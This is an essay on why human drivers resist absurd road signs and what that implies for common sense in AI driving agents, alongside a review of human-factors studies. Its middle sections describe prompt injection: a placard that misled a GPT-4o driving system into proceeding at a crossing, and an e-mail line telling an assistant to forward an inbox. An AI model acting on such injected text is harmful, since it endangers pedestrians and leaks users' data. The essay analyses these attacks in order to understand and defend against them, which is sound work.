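# Why human drivers ignore absurd road signs, and what this shows about common sense in AI agents

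## What an absurd sign is and what drivers are supposed to show

Road signs let people who aren't there tell drivers what lies ahead and what to do. Drivers follow thousands of them, mostly without thinking, and this works because nearly all signs are genuine and sensible. But suppose pedestrians are halfway over a crossing and someone at the kerb holds up a placard reading "Proceed". Almost everyone would presume that a human driver would stop anyway. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested this scene on a driving system built on OpenAI's GPT-4o model. The system stopped for a plain placard but went ahead after the researchers changed the placard's colours.

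The obvious explanation, that the driver has common sense and the machine does not, may be right but is hard to test as stated. A sign can be bad in several unrelated ways, a driver can fail to follow one for reasons other than good judgement, and "common sense" loosely covers a great deal of knowledge and skill.

### A report and an order

A road sign usually gives drivers both information and an order. A picture of a bend tells them that the road curves and implies that they should slow down. A stop sign is mainly an order, but it also tells them that there is a junction ahead where other traffic has priority. Either part can fail without the other. If a worried parent puts up a home-made stop sign at a dangerous junction, the information is true, but the parent has no authority to give the order. If a road crew forgets to take down its "Roadworks ahead" board, the information is now false,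 even though the crew had the authority to put the board up.

The engineer who set a speed limit of 50 chose it for ordinary conditions and isn't there to adjust it for today's fog, so drivers make the adjustment themselves. They treat 50 as a maximum and slow down. They use the same judgment at a green light, which they take as permission to go, but not to drive into people who are still crossing.

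Road workers do use placards to direct traffic forward, and some are authorized to do so. Even then, the driver should wait until the crossing is clear. Who is holding the placard therefore matters, but it is not enough to decide what the driver should do.

### How a sign can be wrong

An absurd sign is one whose message, place or source makes it very unlikely to be a valid instruction, given what its reader sees and knows. The simplest case is a sign with an impossible message, such as a speed limit of 900 km/h on a village street. A driver needs only a rough idea of cars and villages to know that no ordinary car could exceed that limit and no council would set it.

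Other signs have normal content but are in the wrong place or on the wrong object. Examples are a stop sign printed in a billboard advertisement and a real stop sign lying on the back of a lorry on its way to a depot. No driver should brake for either, but both look like ordinary stop signs, so the driver has to notice what the sign is on.

Signs can also conflict with one another, as when "No left turn" stands beside an arrow that makes the left turn compulsory. At least one sign must be wrong, but neither would look odd alone, and the driver may have no way to tell which to believe. The "Proceed" placard instead conflicts with the visible scene. The word and the act of holding a board are both ordinary, but the placard is absurd because there are people on the crossing.

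A plausible false sign is harder to recognise than an absurd one because it looks and reads like a valid sign, though it is false or unauthorised. An example is a well-made "Road closed" board that a resident has put out to keep traffic off the street. A driver can't tell that the board is unauthorised by looking at it. It would help to know the sign's provenance, meaning where the message comes from and what authority its source has, but a driver at 50 km/h rarely knows this.

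Whether a sign seems absurd depends on who reads it. A one-way arrow that points the wrong way is ridiculous to someone who lives on the street but unremarkable to a visitor. People also disagree more than one might expect about what is obvious. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) uses the judgements of 2,046 people on 4,407 everyday statements. Nine of the 21 people who rated the saying that eighty percent of success is showing up disagreed with it. People probably agree much more about pedestrians and cars than about proverbs, but a researcher who labels a test sign "absurd" is still giving one person's judgement, and it would be worth asking some drivers whether they share it.

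### Four things that look like resistance

Driving past a false sign without obeying it doesn't by itself show good sense, because the driver may not have noticed the sign. Someone watching the car in front would drive past a bogus "Stop" sign just as a sceptic would, but would also have driven past a genuine one.

When people say that drivers resist absurd signs, they normally mean that drivers notice the sign and disbelieve it. In a context check, by contrast, the driver slows down, looks for other evidence, and compares the sign's message with the rest of the scene and with background knowledge before deciding whether to obey. The check may well end in obedience, which is right if the sign is valid.

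People also obey signs they don't believe. A driver may be fairly sure that a "Road closed" sign is a neighbour's fake and still take the long way round, because the car ahead did or because a fine would be worse than the detour. In an interview afterwards, this driver would sound as if they had resisted the sign, even though they obeyed it.

Resistance is hard to measure because no single method separates all four. A roadside camera cannot distinguish a driver who missed the sign from one who recognised it as absurd. A questionnaire about whether a sign is believable cannot identify the people who would follow it regardless. Eye-tracking helps only partly with the first problem, since a person can look straight at a sign and take nothing in. The same caution applies to machines, because a car whose camera is too poor to read an absurd sign will ignore it without exercising any judgement.

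### Two errors, with different costs

A driver can wrongly obey a sign that should be disregarded, or wrongly ignore one that is valid and matters. It is easy to avoid just one of these errors; for example, a driver who disregards every sign will never obey a false one.

Some driving software has barely learned to act on road signs. *TrafficSignBench* (2026) uses simulated drives to test whether planners, the programs that choose a vehicle's path, act correctly on 34 kinds of valid traffic sign. Standard planners scored between 2.9 and 9.0 percent overall. Further training on expert driving raised one of them, PlanT-2, from 5.9 to 72.3 percent. Its score fell to 15.4 percent when the researchers withheld the identity of the sign, so it had learned to act on signs and not just to drive better. The overall score somewhat understates obedience, because a planner that obeys the sign still fails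 if it misses its destination. The trained PlanT-2 did that in 24.7 percent of drives and violated a sign in only 3.4 percent. But a planner that has not learned to act on signs would appear to handle false ones well only because it ignores valid ones too.

How much doubt justifies disregarding a sign depends on the loss from each possible mistake. Let *p* be the probability that the sign is valid, *a* the loss from wrongly obeying it and *b* the loss from wrongly ignoring it. Obeying is the better choice when (1 − *p*) × *a* is smaller than *p* × *b*, that is, when *p* is greater than *a* / (*a* + *b*).

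Suppose a driver sees a doubtful stop sign on a quiet street, and running a valid one is 100 times as bad as a needless halt. The driver should then stop if there is even a 1 percent chance that the sign is real. With the "Proceed" placard, wrongly obeying is the worse mistake. If hitting someone is 1,000 times as bad as a short wait, the driver should go only when more than 99.9 percent sure. These figures are invented, and a needless halt on a motorway is dangerous, but the right amount of doubt still depends on what the sign tells drivers to do as well as on how credible it looks. A driver who halts at a probably fake stop sign may therefore be behaving sensibly, and an experiment that counts every such halt as gullibility will make people look worse than they are.

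### Common sense and grounding

Common sense here means everyday knowledge of how things and people normally behave, together with the ability to apply it unprompted. The second half of this definition draws heavily on Brachman and Levesque (2021), who define common sense in *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* as "the ability to make effective use of ordinary, everyday, experiential knowledge" for ordinary practical goals. They complain that AI research had put nearly all its effort into the knowledge. When people tell someone to use a little common sense, they aren't asking for facts such as whether a grizzly bear outweighs a wheelbarrow.

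In Brachman and Levesque's account, much of daily life is routine, including the drive to work. When something unusual interrupts the routine, they say, people first use common sense, which quickly suggests an explanation or a next move, and turn to slower analysis if that fails. A driver at the crossing therefore has to know that cars injure people, think of this on seeing the placard, and act on it. Brachman and Levesque were writing before today's models existed, and their low opinion of AI systems reflects that period, but the gap between having knowledge and using it is still the right thing to examine.

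Recognizing absurd signs can take several kinds of knowledge. *Cosmos-Reason1* (2025), which describes AI models for robots and vehicles, deals with physical common sense, or knowledge of what is possible, impossible or likely in the real world. It sorts this knowledge into space, time and basic physics. Such knowledge would be enough to recognize the 900 km/h limit as absurd, but it would help little with the stop sign on the billboard, because telling an advertisement from an order doesn't depend on physics.

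In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) doubt that good scores on common-sense tests show a general capacity for common sense, which they treat as broad background knowledge about objects, events, beliefs, norms and likely consequences. They gave 23 language models four widely used common-sense tests, revised versions of those tests, and eight other tasks that require the same kind of unstated knowledge. After they allowed for the models' general ability, the test scores consistently predicted performance on only a few of the tasks, chiefly one about characters' false beliefs and one about whether a physical story is plausible. Tests of social common sense were not especially good at predicting performance on social tasks, either. Some of the task sets were small and the models were open ones of modest size, so the result may not carry over to the strongest systems.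 Still, it gives some reason to doubt that common sense is a single quantity that engineers could increase.

Grounding is the connection of words and symbols to perception, action and their consequences. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols inside a machine could mean anything to the machine itself, rather than only to the people who read its output. He compared the problem to learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads only to more characters, so the learner never finds out what any of them refers to. Harnad proposed that a system should first learn to recognise categories of things, such as horses, from sensory input, then attach names to those categories, and only then combine the names to describe things it had not met.

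*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Harnad originally aimed the grounding problem at symbolic AI, meaning programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, whereas today's models are neural networks that learn from data. Harnad has since extended it to current AI, arguing in *Language Writ Large* (2024) that ChatGPT lacks direct sensorimotor grounding and that its words connect to the world only through people whose words are grounded. A car with cameras and brakes is a less clear case than a chatbot, because it has senses of a kind and can act. Harnad's own standard is very demanding, since it requires a robot that nobody could tell from a person in both what it does and what it says. Grounding is also not enough protection by itself, because a driver for whom "stop" is tied to a pedal, a jolt and the thought of what happens otherwise may still obey the neighbour's "Road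 closed" board.

### The AI systems in the comparison

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Given a street photograph and the question "What should the car do?", it might answer "Stop". In the usual design, as Burbano and colleagues describe it, one component turns the image into numerical codes, another turns the question into codes of the same kind, and a language model processes both together to write the answer. This design does not by itself distinguish a stranger's words on a placard from the owner's words in the question.

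Such models can misinterpret what a sign reports even when it gives no order. *SIGNPOST-Bench* (2026) tested 20 of them on working out where a photograph was taken when text in the scene pointed somewhere else. The conflicting text increased the median error by a factor of 4.8. On average, it drew every model's guesses towards the false location, but only 6.5 to 20.1 percent of the guesses landed within 50 km of it. The models were therefore mostly giving the text too much weight rather than simply repeating it.

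An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions, in software or through a vehicle or robot. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that an agent makes plans, adapts during multi-step tasks and works with little or no human oversight. A vision-language model becomes part of an agent when other software applies the brakes in response to its answer "Stop".

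Prompt injection is text placed in material an AI system reads so that the system treats it as an instruction. In a typical case, an assistant that summarises e-mail reads a message containing a line that tells it to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) classes this as indirect prompt injection, because the attacker leaves text where the system will find it and never talks to the system. It also includes instructions hidden in images in this class. A placard in front of a car's camera uses the same method in the physical world, and UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* calls this "environmental indirect prompt injection".

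The owner of an e-mail assistant can reasonably want it never to follow instructions in the messages it summarises. A self-driving car cannot treat road signs that way, because they are instructions, in text and symbols, that strangers have put in its path. It has to work out which ones count and follow those.

### The argument

The comparison between drivers and machines can now take a form that evidence could count against. It has four premises:

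1. Drivers resist absurd signs while obeying valid ones.
2. They do so by expectation, context and social norms (a social norm being a shared expectation about what people in a given role do and may demand of others).
3. AI agents lack some of these.
4. Training agents in them would protect against manipulation in general.

So developers should try to give agents the common sense that drivers have. *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, on Schneier on Security, makes a closely related argument using a fast-food worker instead of a driver.

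The premises are fairly independent. Premise 2 could fail even if premise 1 holds, for instance if drivers escape bad signs mainly by not noticing them. Premise 4 does not follow from the other three because it depends on transfer, meaning improvement on tasks that differ from those used in training. An agent might learn to distrust odd placards and still trust odd e-mails. Premise 4 could also be true if premise 1 were false, since a machine might benefit from a habit of checking that people recommend but rarely practise. But the case for copying drivers rests on premise 1, because if drivers obey bad signs about as readily as the machines do, they don't have much of a defence to copy.

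## How far drivers really resist false and absurd signs

The evidence about absurd signs on real roads is thin and comes mostly from pranks. Surveys are more systematic, but they record only what people say they would do.

### Pranks on electronic signs

In January 2009 someone broke into two portable roadworks signs near the University of Texas in Austin and replaced their warnings. NBC DFW's *Zombies Run TxDOT is Not Amused* quotes the new messages, which included "Caution! Zombies ahead!!!" and "Run for cold climates". The messages stayed up for a few hours, into the Monday morning commute, so many drivers must have seen them.

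Television cameras caught many of those drivers slowing down to read the signs, according to Wolfson's *Construction signs warn of zombies* (2009), which also quotes a student who had driven past and found it funny. In Petroski's *Sign hacker broadcasts zombie warnings* (2009), a traffic controller named Bruce Jones said the biggest danger came from drivers who slowed or stopped to take pictures. Jones had turned his own truck round for a second look.

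None of this sounds as if drivers believed the signs, but nobody seems to have counted cars, measured speeds or surveyed drivers about them. Reporters covering a prank also had good reason to look for people who enjoyed it. If one driver in fifty had taken a side street just in case, the news reports would not show it.

The pranks are also a poor test of obedience because most of them gave drivers nothing to obey. In *A Risk Based Approach to Intelligent Transportation Systems Security*, a dissertation on hacked message signs, Bakhsh Kelarestaghi (2019) notes that hackers have mostly posted funny or offensive messages. According to Krebs on Security (2014), at least three highway signs in North Carolina read "Hack by Sun Hacker" during a series of break-ins in 2014. That message contains no instruction, and even a command like "Run!" is hard to follow while driving.

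A few prank signs came closer to giving drivers an instruction they could follow. MPR News' *It ain't politics but it's funny* (2009) reported that in February 2009 a sign near Collinsville, Illinois, read "DAILY LANE CLOSURES DUE TO ZOMBIES". Lanes do close every day, so a driver could disbelieve the zombies and still move over. Associated Press' *Hacked construction signs call Trump a lizard* reported that early commuters near Dallas saw a sign reading "Work is canceled. Go back home." Any of them could have turned back at the next exit, but nobody appears to have checked whether anyone did.

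Circumstances can make an absurd sign more believable. During the coronavirus outbreak, someone put a home-made sign beside Interstate 80 telling people from other states that Pennsylvania was closed. The mayor of the nearby borough told WNEP, a local television station, that he took the sign for a joke when he first saw it, on social media as far as he could remember. In an ordinary year, it would be hard to believe that a state had closed, but during lockdowns a visitor from New Jersey might have had to think about it. WNEP's story doesn't mention anyone who turned back.

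### What drivers say they would do

Bakhsh Kelarestaghi, Ermagun and colleagues (2020), in *Choice of speed under compromised Dynamic Message Signs*, surveyed 4,302 drivers from ten US states and the District of Columbia. They showed the drivers the same absurd message and compared their answers with what they said about a plausible one. They recruited the drivers in late 2018 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay.

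Respondents imagined driving towards a city centre on a highway with a 60 mph limit and seeing an electronic sign. Two of the messages were realistic: "Road Closure due to Police Activity" and "Heavy Traffic due to accident". The other two were "Read the News Today, Oh Boy!" and "Zombies ahead run!" For each message, they rated how likely they were to do nothing, speed up, slow down or stop, on a five-point scale from extremely unlikely to extremely likely.

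More than 70 percent of respondents said they would probably slow down for the road closure sign, and the answers for the heavy traffic sign were similar. About half said they would do nothing in response to the zombie sign. In Bakhsh Kelarestaghi's dissertation, which uses the same survey, about 15 percent said they would slow down for the zombie sign and about 3 percent said they would stop. About 95 percent said they would not speed up, even though the sign said "run."

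Drivers can slow down for the zombie sign without believing it, so the other half did not necessarily believe in the zombies. People also rated each response separately, so the shares need not add up to 100. In the dissertation, 57 percent thought they would photograph the sign, 70 percent thought they would talk to a passenger about it, and a third thought they would call or text someone. In the speed-choice study, people who expected to take a picture or use the phone were also more likely to expect to slow down. That fits what Jones saw in Austin. An absurd sign can therefore cause a crash by distracting drivers, even if none of them believe it.

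Changing route is better evidence of belief, because it inconveniences the driver and does nothing to satisfy curiosity. The dissertation also gives average scores for changing route, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 5 (extremely likely). Two of its realistic messages were not in the speed-choice study.

| Message | Average likelihood of changing route |
|---|---|
| "Downtown Under Terrorist Attack" | 4.24 |
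| "Road Closure Due to Police Activity" | 3.69 |
| "Heavy Traffic Due to Accident" | 3.51 |
| "Storm Watch, Flooding in Area Soon" | 3.15 |
| "Zombies ahead run!" | 1.42 |
| "Read The News Today, Oh Boy!" | 1.33 |

The gap between responses to the road closure and zombie messages is the best evidence for the first premise. Both messages warn of trouble ahead, and 67 percent of respondents said they were likely to change route for the closure. The dissertation gives no such percentage for the zombies, but it can be at most 14 percent, because the average score was 1.42 and anyone who answered "somewhat likely" or "extremely likely" scored at least three points above the minimum of 1. The news message is less informative because it mentions no danger and no road, so even a driver who took it seriously would have had no reason to turn off.

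Drivers' answers seem to depend on how bad a mistake would be as well as on how plausible the message is. Terrorist attacks on city centres are far rarer than traffic jams, yet more than 80 percent of respondents said they would probably divert for a message about an attack, against 64 percent for heavy traffic. If they were imagining the same trip, the sign was warning them about their own destination. They might be killed if they wrongly ignored it and would only miss an errand if they wrongly obeyed it, so it makes sense to turn round even if an attack is fairly unlikely. Zombies would be worse still, but they are so improbable that the stakes hardly matter.

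### Who complies more

In the speed-choice study, women, Black drivers, older drivers, drivers with a disability and people who trusted message signs said they would comply more readily than others. White drivers, people who found driving tedious and people who drove 16 to 20 hours a week were more likely to ignore the messages. The pattern varied from message to message, and most of these differences are little evidence of judgement, because ignoring a realistic road-closure sign doesn't show good judgement.

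People who regularly read message signs were less likely than others to ignore the two traffic messages, but more likely to ignore the zombie message. We would expect this if knowing what such signs normally say helps people notice a message that doesn't belong. The effect was small, and regular readers may differ from other drivers in ways the survey did not measure.

The results for careful drivers (those who said they signalled, watched other vehicles and kept to the rules) are harder to interpret. Bakhsh Kelarestaghi and colleagues write in their summary that rule-abiding drivers tend to slow down for fabricated messages, but in their estimates for the zombie sign, the same habits are associated with doing nothing.

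Two other papers report similar findings but add less support than they seem to. *The Impact of Potentially Realistic Fabricated Road Sign Messages on Route Change* (2022) uses 4,706 licensed drivers' answers about the messages on heavy traffic, the road closure and the storm. It concludes that a hacker could use such messages to steer traffic, and that people who expect to change route also tend to expect to slow down. In the dissertation's analysis of route changes, women, experienced drivers and people comfortable with technology were more inclined to change route. City dwellers and people who have trouble finding their way were less inclined to, perhaps because an unfamiliar detour worried them more than the sign did.

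Ermagun, Kelarestaghi and colleagues (2020) studied fabricated messages at roadworks in *Speed up to Hit the Worker* and concluded that drivers "normally follow the announcement". Drivers who had seen a fabricated message before were less likely to say they would speed up, which suggests that experience offers some protection. People with higher incomes were more likely to say they would speed up.

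These papers almost certainly all draw on one survey. The speed-choice study collected 4,706 completed questionnaires and discarded 404 as invalid, leaving 4,302. These two numbers are also the sample sizes of the route-change and work-zone studies. If paid online respondents misjudge their own behaviour, all the results are wrong in the same way.

### When the false sign is a good one

Drivers rarely resist a false message that looks ordinary. In *Traffic networks are vulnerable to disinformation attacks* (2021), Waniek, Raman and colleagues showed 1,000 people a picture of a "ROAD AHEAD CLOSED" sign and asked how likely they were to follow it, on a scale from 0 to 10. Ninety-seven percent chose 6 or more.

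A separate group of 3,301 people saw a text message from "SMSAlert" that reported an accident on a certain road and asked drivers to use other routes. 89 percent chose 6 or more for following it, and 55 percent for passing it on to friends. A text advertising a one-day sale at the retailer Target scored lower, at 50 percent.

The 97 percent for "Road ahead closed" is well above the 67 percent who would probably divert for "Road Closure Due to Police Activity", but the two figures aren't comparable. Answering 6 out of 10 shows a weaker commitment than answering "somewhat likely" on a five-point scale. A driver also has little choice when the road ahead is closed, while police activity might affect a different road or be over in ten minutes.

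Waniek and colleagues call these results worrying, and they are for a city's traffic managers. The researchers suggest that people go along with fake traffic alerts because the alerts seem harmless and, unlike fraudulent e-mails, don't ask anyone to click on a link or hand over information. But the results are weak evidence of gullibility, because respondents had only the message to go on. If a needless detour and a drive up to a real barrier each waste ten minutes, a driver should follow the sign whenever it is more likely than not to be genuine. Nearly all "road closed" signs are genuine, so someone who answered 10 out of 10 was giving the right answer.

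Neither survey measured how much evidence against a sign a driver would need before ignoring it, because neither team included a clue that the sign was false. Such a clue could have been cars arriving from the direction of the supposedly closed road, or a board with the name of a company that has nothing to do with roads. Without one, drivers can't use common sense to judge whether a sign is false. Waniek and colleagues therefore propose that navigation apps let people near a reported incident confirm or deny it, as Waze already does, rather than asking drivers to be more sceptical.

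### Intentions and actual driving

Both teams acknowledge that people may not do what they say. Waniek and colleagues expected respondents to overstate their willingness to act, so they simulated the effect of false alerts on Chicago's traffic using a wide range of compliance rates instead of the survey's figures. Bakhsh Kelarestaghi and colleagues concede that a driving simulator might capture behaviour better, but defend their survey by arguing that simulator samples are small and local and that few people have ever encountered a hacked sign. About a tenth of their respondents, some 430 people, had encountered one while driving and could have described what they did, but the paper analyses only intentions.

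Some evidence comes from actual driving, though it concerns ordinary messages. In a field study by Erke, Sagberg and Hagman (2007), summarised by Bakhsh Kelarestaghi, almost all drivers who saw a road-closure message avoided the closed section, and they slowed down considerably, but only 20 percent took the alternative route that the sign recommended. Most drivers accepted the report of the closure but decided for themselves whether to follow the advice. This suggests that the surveys do not greatly exaggerate how readily people act on a plausible closure, and may even understate it.

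*Comprehensive Analysis of Dynamic Message Sign Impact on Driver Behavior* (2019) compares the routes people said they would take with the ones they chose in a simulator. Most said they would take the interstate or the route their navigation device suggested, but their choices in the simulator often differed. Messages about crashes and colour-coded displays of traffic seemed to influence them, while plain distances and travel times did not. This shows that a sign can change a plan that a driver had described with some confidence. It doesn't show that people misjudge their response to a particular sign, because the survey asked about general preferences.

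### Following directions against the evidence

An instruction that sounds normal but contradicts the surroundings is a harder test of judgement. Satellite navigation has given drivers many such instructions. *Understanding Death by GPS* (2017), by Lin, Kuehl and colleagues, analysed 158 detailed news reports of separate catastrophic incidents involving navigation devices. The study used methods from public health and communication research to look for recurring themes and examine the device's role in each incident.

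heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 52 "Deaths caused by GPS"*, an article about the analysis, describes the kind of error involved. Some devices treat a ferry crossing as a road. In one fatal case, a device announced "next road on the right" at a roundabout and so directed the driver to a motorway exit. There is nothing odd about being told to take the next road on the right. The instruction was bad only because of what was there, which the driver was in a better position to see than the device was.

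Lin and colleagues put much of the blame on the technology. They found that missing road data contributed to more than 24 percent of the incidents (at least 38 of the 158). They recommend better maps of local traffic rules, routes that account for the weather, and clearer spoken and visual instructions at complicated junctions. These changes would reduce the number of bad instructions, but they would not make drivers better at rejecting the rest.

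News reports cannot show how often drivers fail in this way, because journalists write about the car in the lake and not about the surely far larger number of drivers who saw the water and stopped. Some victims also had no obvious warning to ignore, since a driver at night or in a storm may see very little. The 158 incidents do show that ordinary drivers sometimes follow an instruction that the scene should have led them to reject, even with their lives at stake. When a device has been right on hundreds of earlier trips, drivers have good reason to trust it and so little reason to keep checking it. Much the same is true of road signs.

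In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) found that people in a staged emergency followed a faulty robot even though it had already given them grounds for doubt. Each participant first interacted with the robot in a routine task, to see how it behaved. The researchers then set off fire alarms and released artificial smoke to create urgency, and watched whether the participant would follow the robot's directions. They describe the result as overtrust. A robot indoors is very different from a road sign, and volunteers in an experiment may assume that nobody will let them come to harm. But drivers also have to decide quickly, and at 50 km/h they have even less time to reconsider.

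### What is left of the first premise

Drivers are best at resisting signs whose messages are ridiculous in themselves. Few say they would change route because of a zombie warning, and there is no report of anyone fleeing the one in Austin. But because drivers reject signs for being implausible, they have almost no defence against plausible false ones, and it is hard to see how they could detect these without further evidence.

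The "Proceed" placard belongs to neither group. A driver can dismiss "Zombies ahead run!" just by reading it, but has to look at the crossing to dismiss the placard. The most similar case in this evidence is therefore the navigation device at the roundabout, which is also where drivers did worst. Pedestrians in plain view are much harder to overlook than a badly labelled exit, though.

None of these studies showed an absurd sign to someone driving on a road or in a simulator. The closest is a simulator experiment with 32 people by Harms and colleagues (2018), cited by Bakhsh Kelarestaghi and colleagues. Drivers slowed down significantly to read messages unrelated to traffic, but the messages gave them nothing to disobey, so the experiment could not measure resistance.

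A better experiment would use orders that a driver can carry out, such as "Proceed", "Turn back" or "Use left lane", and make them steadily less believable by changing the scene around them. It would also include valid signs. The researchers could then show the same scenes to a driving system and compare the results. Almost everyone would expect the human to do better at the crossing, and they would probably be right, but we can still only guess how much better.

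## What drivers expect and what they miss

The survey respondents had all read the zombie message before answering. Drivers on a real road have to notice a sign before they can disbelieve it, and what they notice depends heavily on what they expect to see.

Driver expectancy means drivers' predictions, based on experience, about what a road will contain, including which signs appear and where. In countries where people drive on the right, most signs are on the right, so drivers learn to look there first. This habit usually helps them find signs quickly on a busy street, where there is more to look at than they have time for, but it works badly when a sign is somewhere else.

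### Signs in the wrong place

In *The relation between driving experience and recognition of road signs*, Borowsky, Shinar and colleagues compared 20 drivers who had at least five years' experience with 20 who had six months at most. The drivers saw 160 photographs of streets and roads for 2.5 seconds each while an eye tracker followed their gaze. After each photograph, they answered a yes-or-no question about something in it, such as a sign, a pedestrian or a balcony. Eight photographs contained a "No left turn" or "No right turn" sign, which the researchers had placed on the right in four and on the left in the other four. They counted a sign as identified only if the driver had looked at it at least once and answered correctly.

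| Estimated chance of identifying the sign | On the right (expected) | On the left (unexpected) |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced drivers, "No left turn" | 94% | 53% |
| New drivers, "No left turn" | 82% | 82% |
| Experienced drivers, "No right turn" | 88% | 53% |
| New drivers, "No right turn" | 67% | 82% |

Experienced drivers beat the beginners on the right and did much worse on the left. The percentages are imprecise because there were only eight photographs, but the experienced drivers' drop of 35 to 41 points is large.

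Besides looking in the wrong direction, drivers needed more time to identify signs on the left. To have a 95 percent chance of identifying a sign, experienced drivers had to look at it for a total of 233 milliseconds when it was on the right and 372 when it was on the left. The side stopped making a difference only at about 670 milliseconds. A familiar position therefore seems to help drivers read a sign as well as find it.

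Drivers can also miss a sign when they know what they are looking for. In *Visual search of traffic scenes*, Theeuwes (1991) told 72 drivers to look for a traffic sign, a cyclist or a car. They saw a street without the target for half a second, then saw the street again and pressed a button to say whether the target was there. They missed more targets in unlikely places than in likely ones. In one scene with a give-way sign at a crossing, they answered wrongly 6 percent of the time when the sign was on the right and 33 percent when it was on the left.

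One group had targets only in unlikely places but didn't learn to look there, even after going through the whole series twice. Theeuwes concluded that drivers mostly fail to see objects in such places at all, rather than seeing them late. But in several scenes, drivers found the target faster in the place that two observers had intuitively judged unlikely than in the likely one.

These results apply directly to a stop sign on a billboard or on the back of a lorry. An experienced driver may pass it without braking because they never identified it as a stop sign. A learner might recognise it and then have to work out that it isn't meant for them.

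### New signs on familiar roads

A sign can also be in the right place but have a new message. In *Do familiarity and expectations change perception?*, Martens and Fox (2007) recorded the eye movements of people who drove the same simulated route about five times a day. The drivers had priority at one intersection for the first 24 drives. The researchers then replaced the sign there with a give-way sign and added matching road markings.

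The drivers glanced at the new sign, but only two of the 12 responded to it, both after crossing the markings. As the drives went on, their glances at signs had become shorter while their memory of the signs had improved. They were presumably checking that a familiar sign was still there rather than reading it.

Someone new to the route might have missed the sign too, so this result alone doesn't prove that familiarity was the cause. Martens's *The Danger of Incorrect Expectations in Driving* describes an experiment in a better simulator that makes familiarity look less important. After 19 drives, an ordinary road became a No-Entry road, and some drivers entered it anyway. Varying the earlier drives made no difference, and drivers made the same mistake when they met the No-Entry sign on their first drive, because the road looked like one they could enter.

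An extra yellow sign reduced errors, but only a spoken message inside the car kept everyone out. *The failure to respond to changes in the road environment* (2018), a later article on the No-Entry change, adds that a general warning to look was enough and that drivers didn't need to be told what had changed.

In *Does Familiarity breed inattention?*, Charlton and Starkey (2012) studied familiarity over a longer period. They paid 29 people to drive a simulated 24 km stretch of New Zealand road in 20 sessions over three months, and 24 finished. Another 30 people came for a single session. They asked everyone to beep the horn and name anything interesting, unusual or hazardous, and every Volkswagen Beetle. By the fifth and sixth sessions, the regulars volunteered remarks about "zoning out" and "going on autopilot".

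In three of the sessions, Charlton and Starkey changed parts of the scene, including translating a large direction sign into German. This is the closest any of these experiments came to an absurd sign. Only two of the regulars ever reported it, and only three of the 30 newcomers did, so familiarity can't be the main explanation. Drivers who don't need directions probably don't read direction signs in any language.

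Familiarity seems to have mattered more for warning signs. When a new pedestrian warning appeared in the nineteenth session, 21 percent of the regulars reported it, compared with 63 percent of the newcomers. Some regulars may have seen it and not bothered to beep, but the sign was new and the instructions asked them to report anything unusual.

The regulars still noticed some things. When the researchers removed the centreline for 160 metres, 83 percent of the regulars reported it in the third session and 92 percent in the nineteenth. They also spotted the Volkswagens from much further away than in the early sessions. Charlton and Starkey explain this with two processes. One is conscious, and the other compares the scene with stored examples of past driving without the driver being aware of it. They suggest that practice tunes the unconscious process to things the driver regularly uses. People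 steer by a centreline all the time but can drive for months without using most signs.

Drivers also miss changes to speed limits, which they do use. In *Dynamic traffic management on a familiar road*, Harms and Brookhuis (2016) had 24 people drive a route 19 times in a simulator. Electronic signs over the motorway showed a limit of 80 km/h until the last drive, when four of the eight signs showed 100. Fourteen of the 24 drivers (58 percent) failed to notice. If a driver had an independent 50 percent chance of noticing each changed sign, the chance of missing all four would be about 6 percent, the figure Harms and Brookhuis use for comparison. The actual rate was far higher, so the chances were clearly not independent. A driver who had stopped reading the signs by the first change was probably still not reading them at the fourth.

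In an earlier account of the experiment, published in *Verkeersmanagement*, Harms (2013) notes that even drivers who had complained about the low limit missed the increase. Nine drivers said they had expected that the limits might change, but only five of them saw the change. Drivers could therefore miss new information even when they wanted it or knew it might come.

### How surprise works

Unexpected things can also hold people's attention, and much of the evidence for this comes from infants. Infants can't say what they expect, so psychologists use the violation-of-expectation method. They show an infant an ordinary event, such as a ball stopping before the edge of a table, and a nearly identical one that breaks a rule, such as a ball rolling off the edge and hovering. If infants look longer at the hovering ball, psychologists infer that the infants expected it to fall.

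That inference is open to dispute. Liu, Lydic and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain*, point out that the two events must differ visibly, so infants might be reacting to how the scene looks rather than to the broken rule. Other bodily signs of surprise are less consistent than looking time. Michel, Langeloh and colleagues (2025), in *No clear evidence for a domain-general violation of expectation effect*, measured the pupils of 21 infants during four kinds of violation and found no clear general effect.

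Infants' behavior after the event is harder to explain by the event's appearance alone. In *Observing the unexpected enhances infants' learning and exploration*, Stahl and Feigenson (2015) tested 110 infants aged 11 months. Those who had seen an object break a rule learned more about it, and explored it more, than those who had seen it behave normally. The way they explored it also matched what they had seen. According to Smithsonian Magazine, infants banged a toy car that had seemed to pass through a wall, and picked up and dropped one that had seemed to roll over a gap without falling. Liu and colleagues mention a finding that infants stopped exploring once they saw an archway in the wall.

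Drivers do something similar in a context check. They notice something odd, investigate it and stop once they have an explanation. Jones, the traffic controller who turned his truck round for a second look at the zombie sign in Austin, did at least the first two.

A simple formula gives the size of a surprise:

surprise = −log₂ *p*

Surprise can be measured in bits as −log₂(*p*), where *p* is the probability the observer had given to what then appeared. Suppose a driver thinks there is a 1 in 4 chance that the next sign will be a speed limit. If it is, the surprise is −log₂(1/4), or 2 bits. If the driver gives a sign reading "Turn back" a 1 in 10,000 chance, seeing one produces about 13.3 bits. Each halving of the probability adds one bit, and an event the observer was certain would happen produces none. These probabilities are invented, and another driver might assign different ones. Researchers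 also use prediction error to measure surprise in AI models that predict video.

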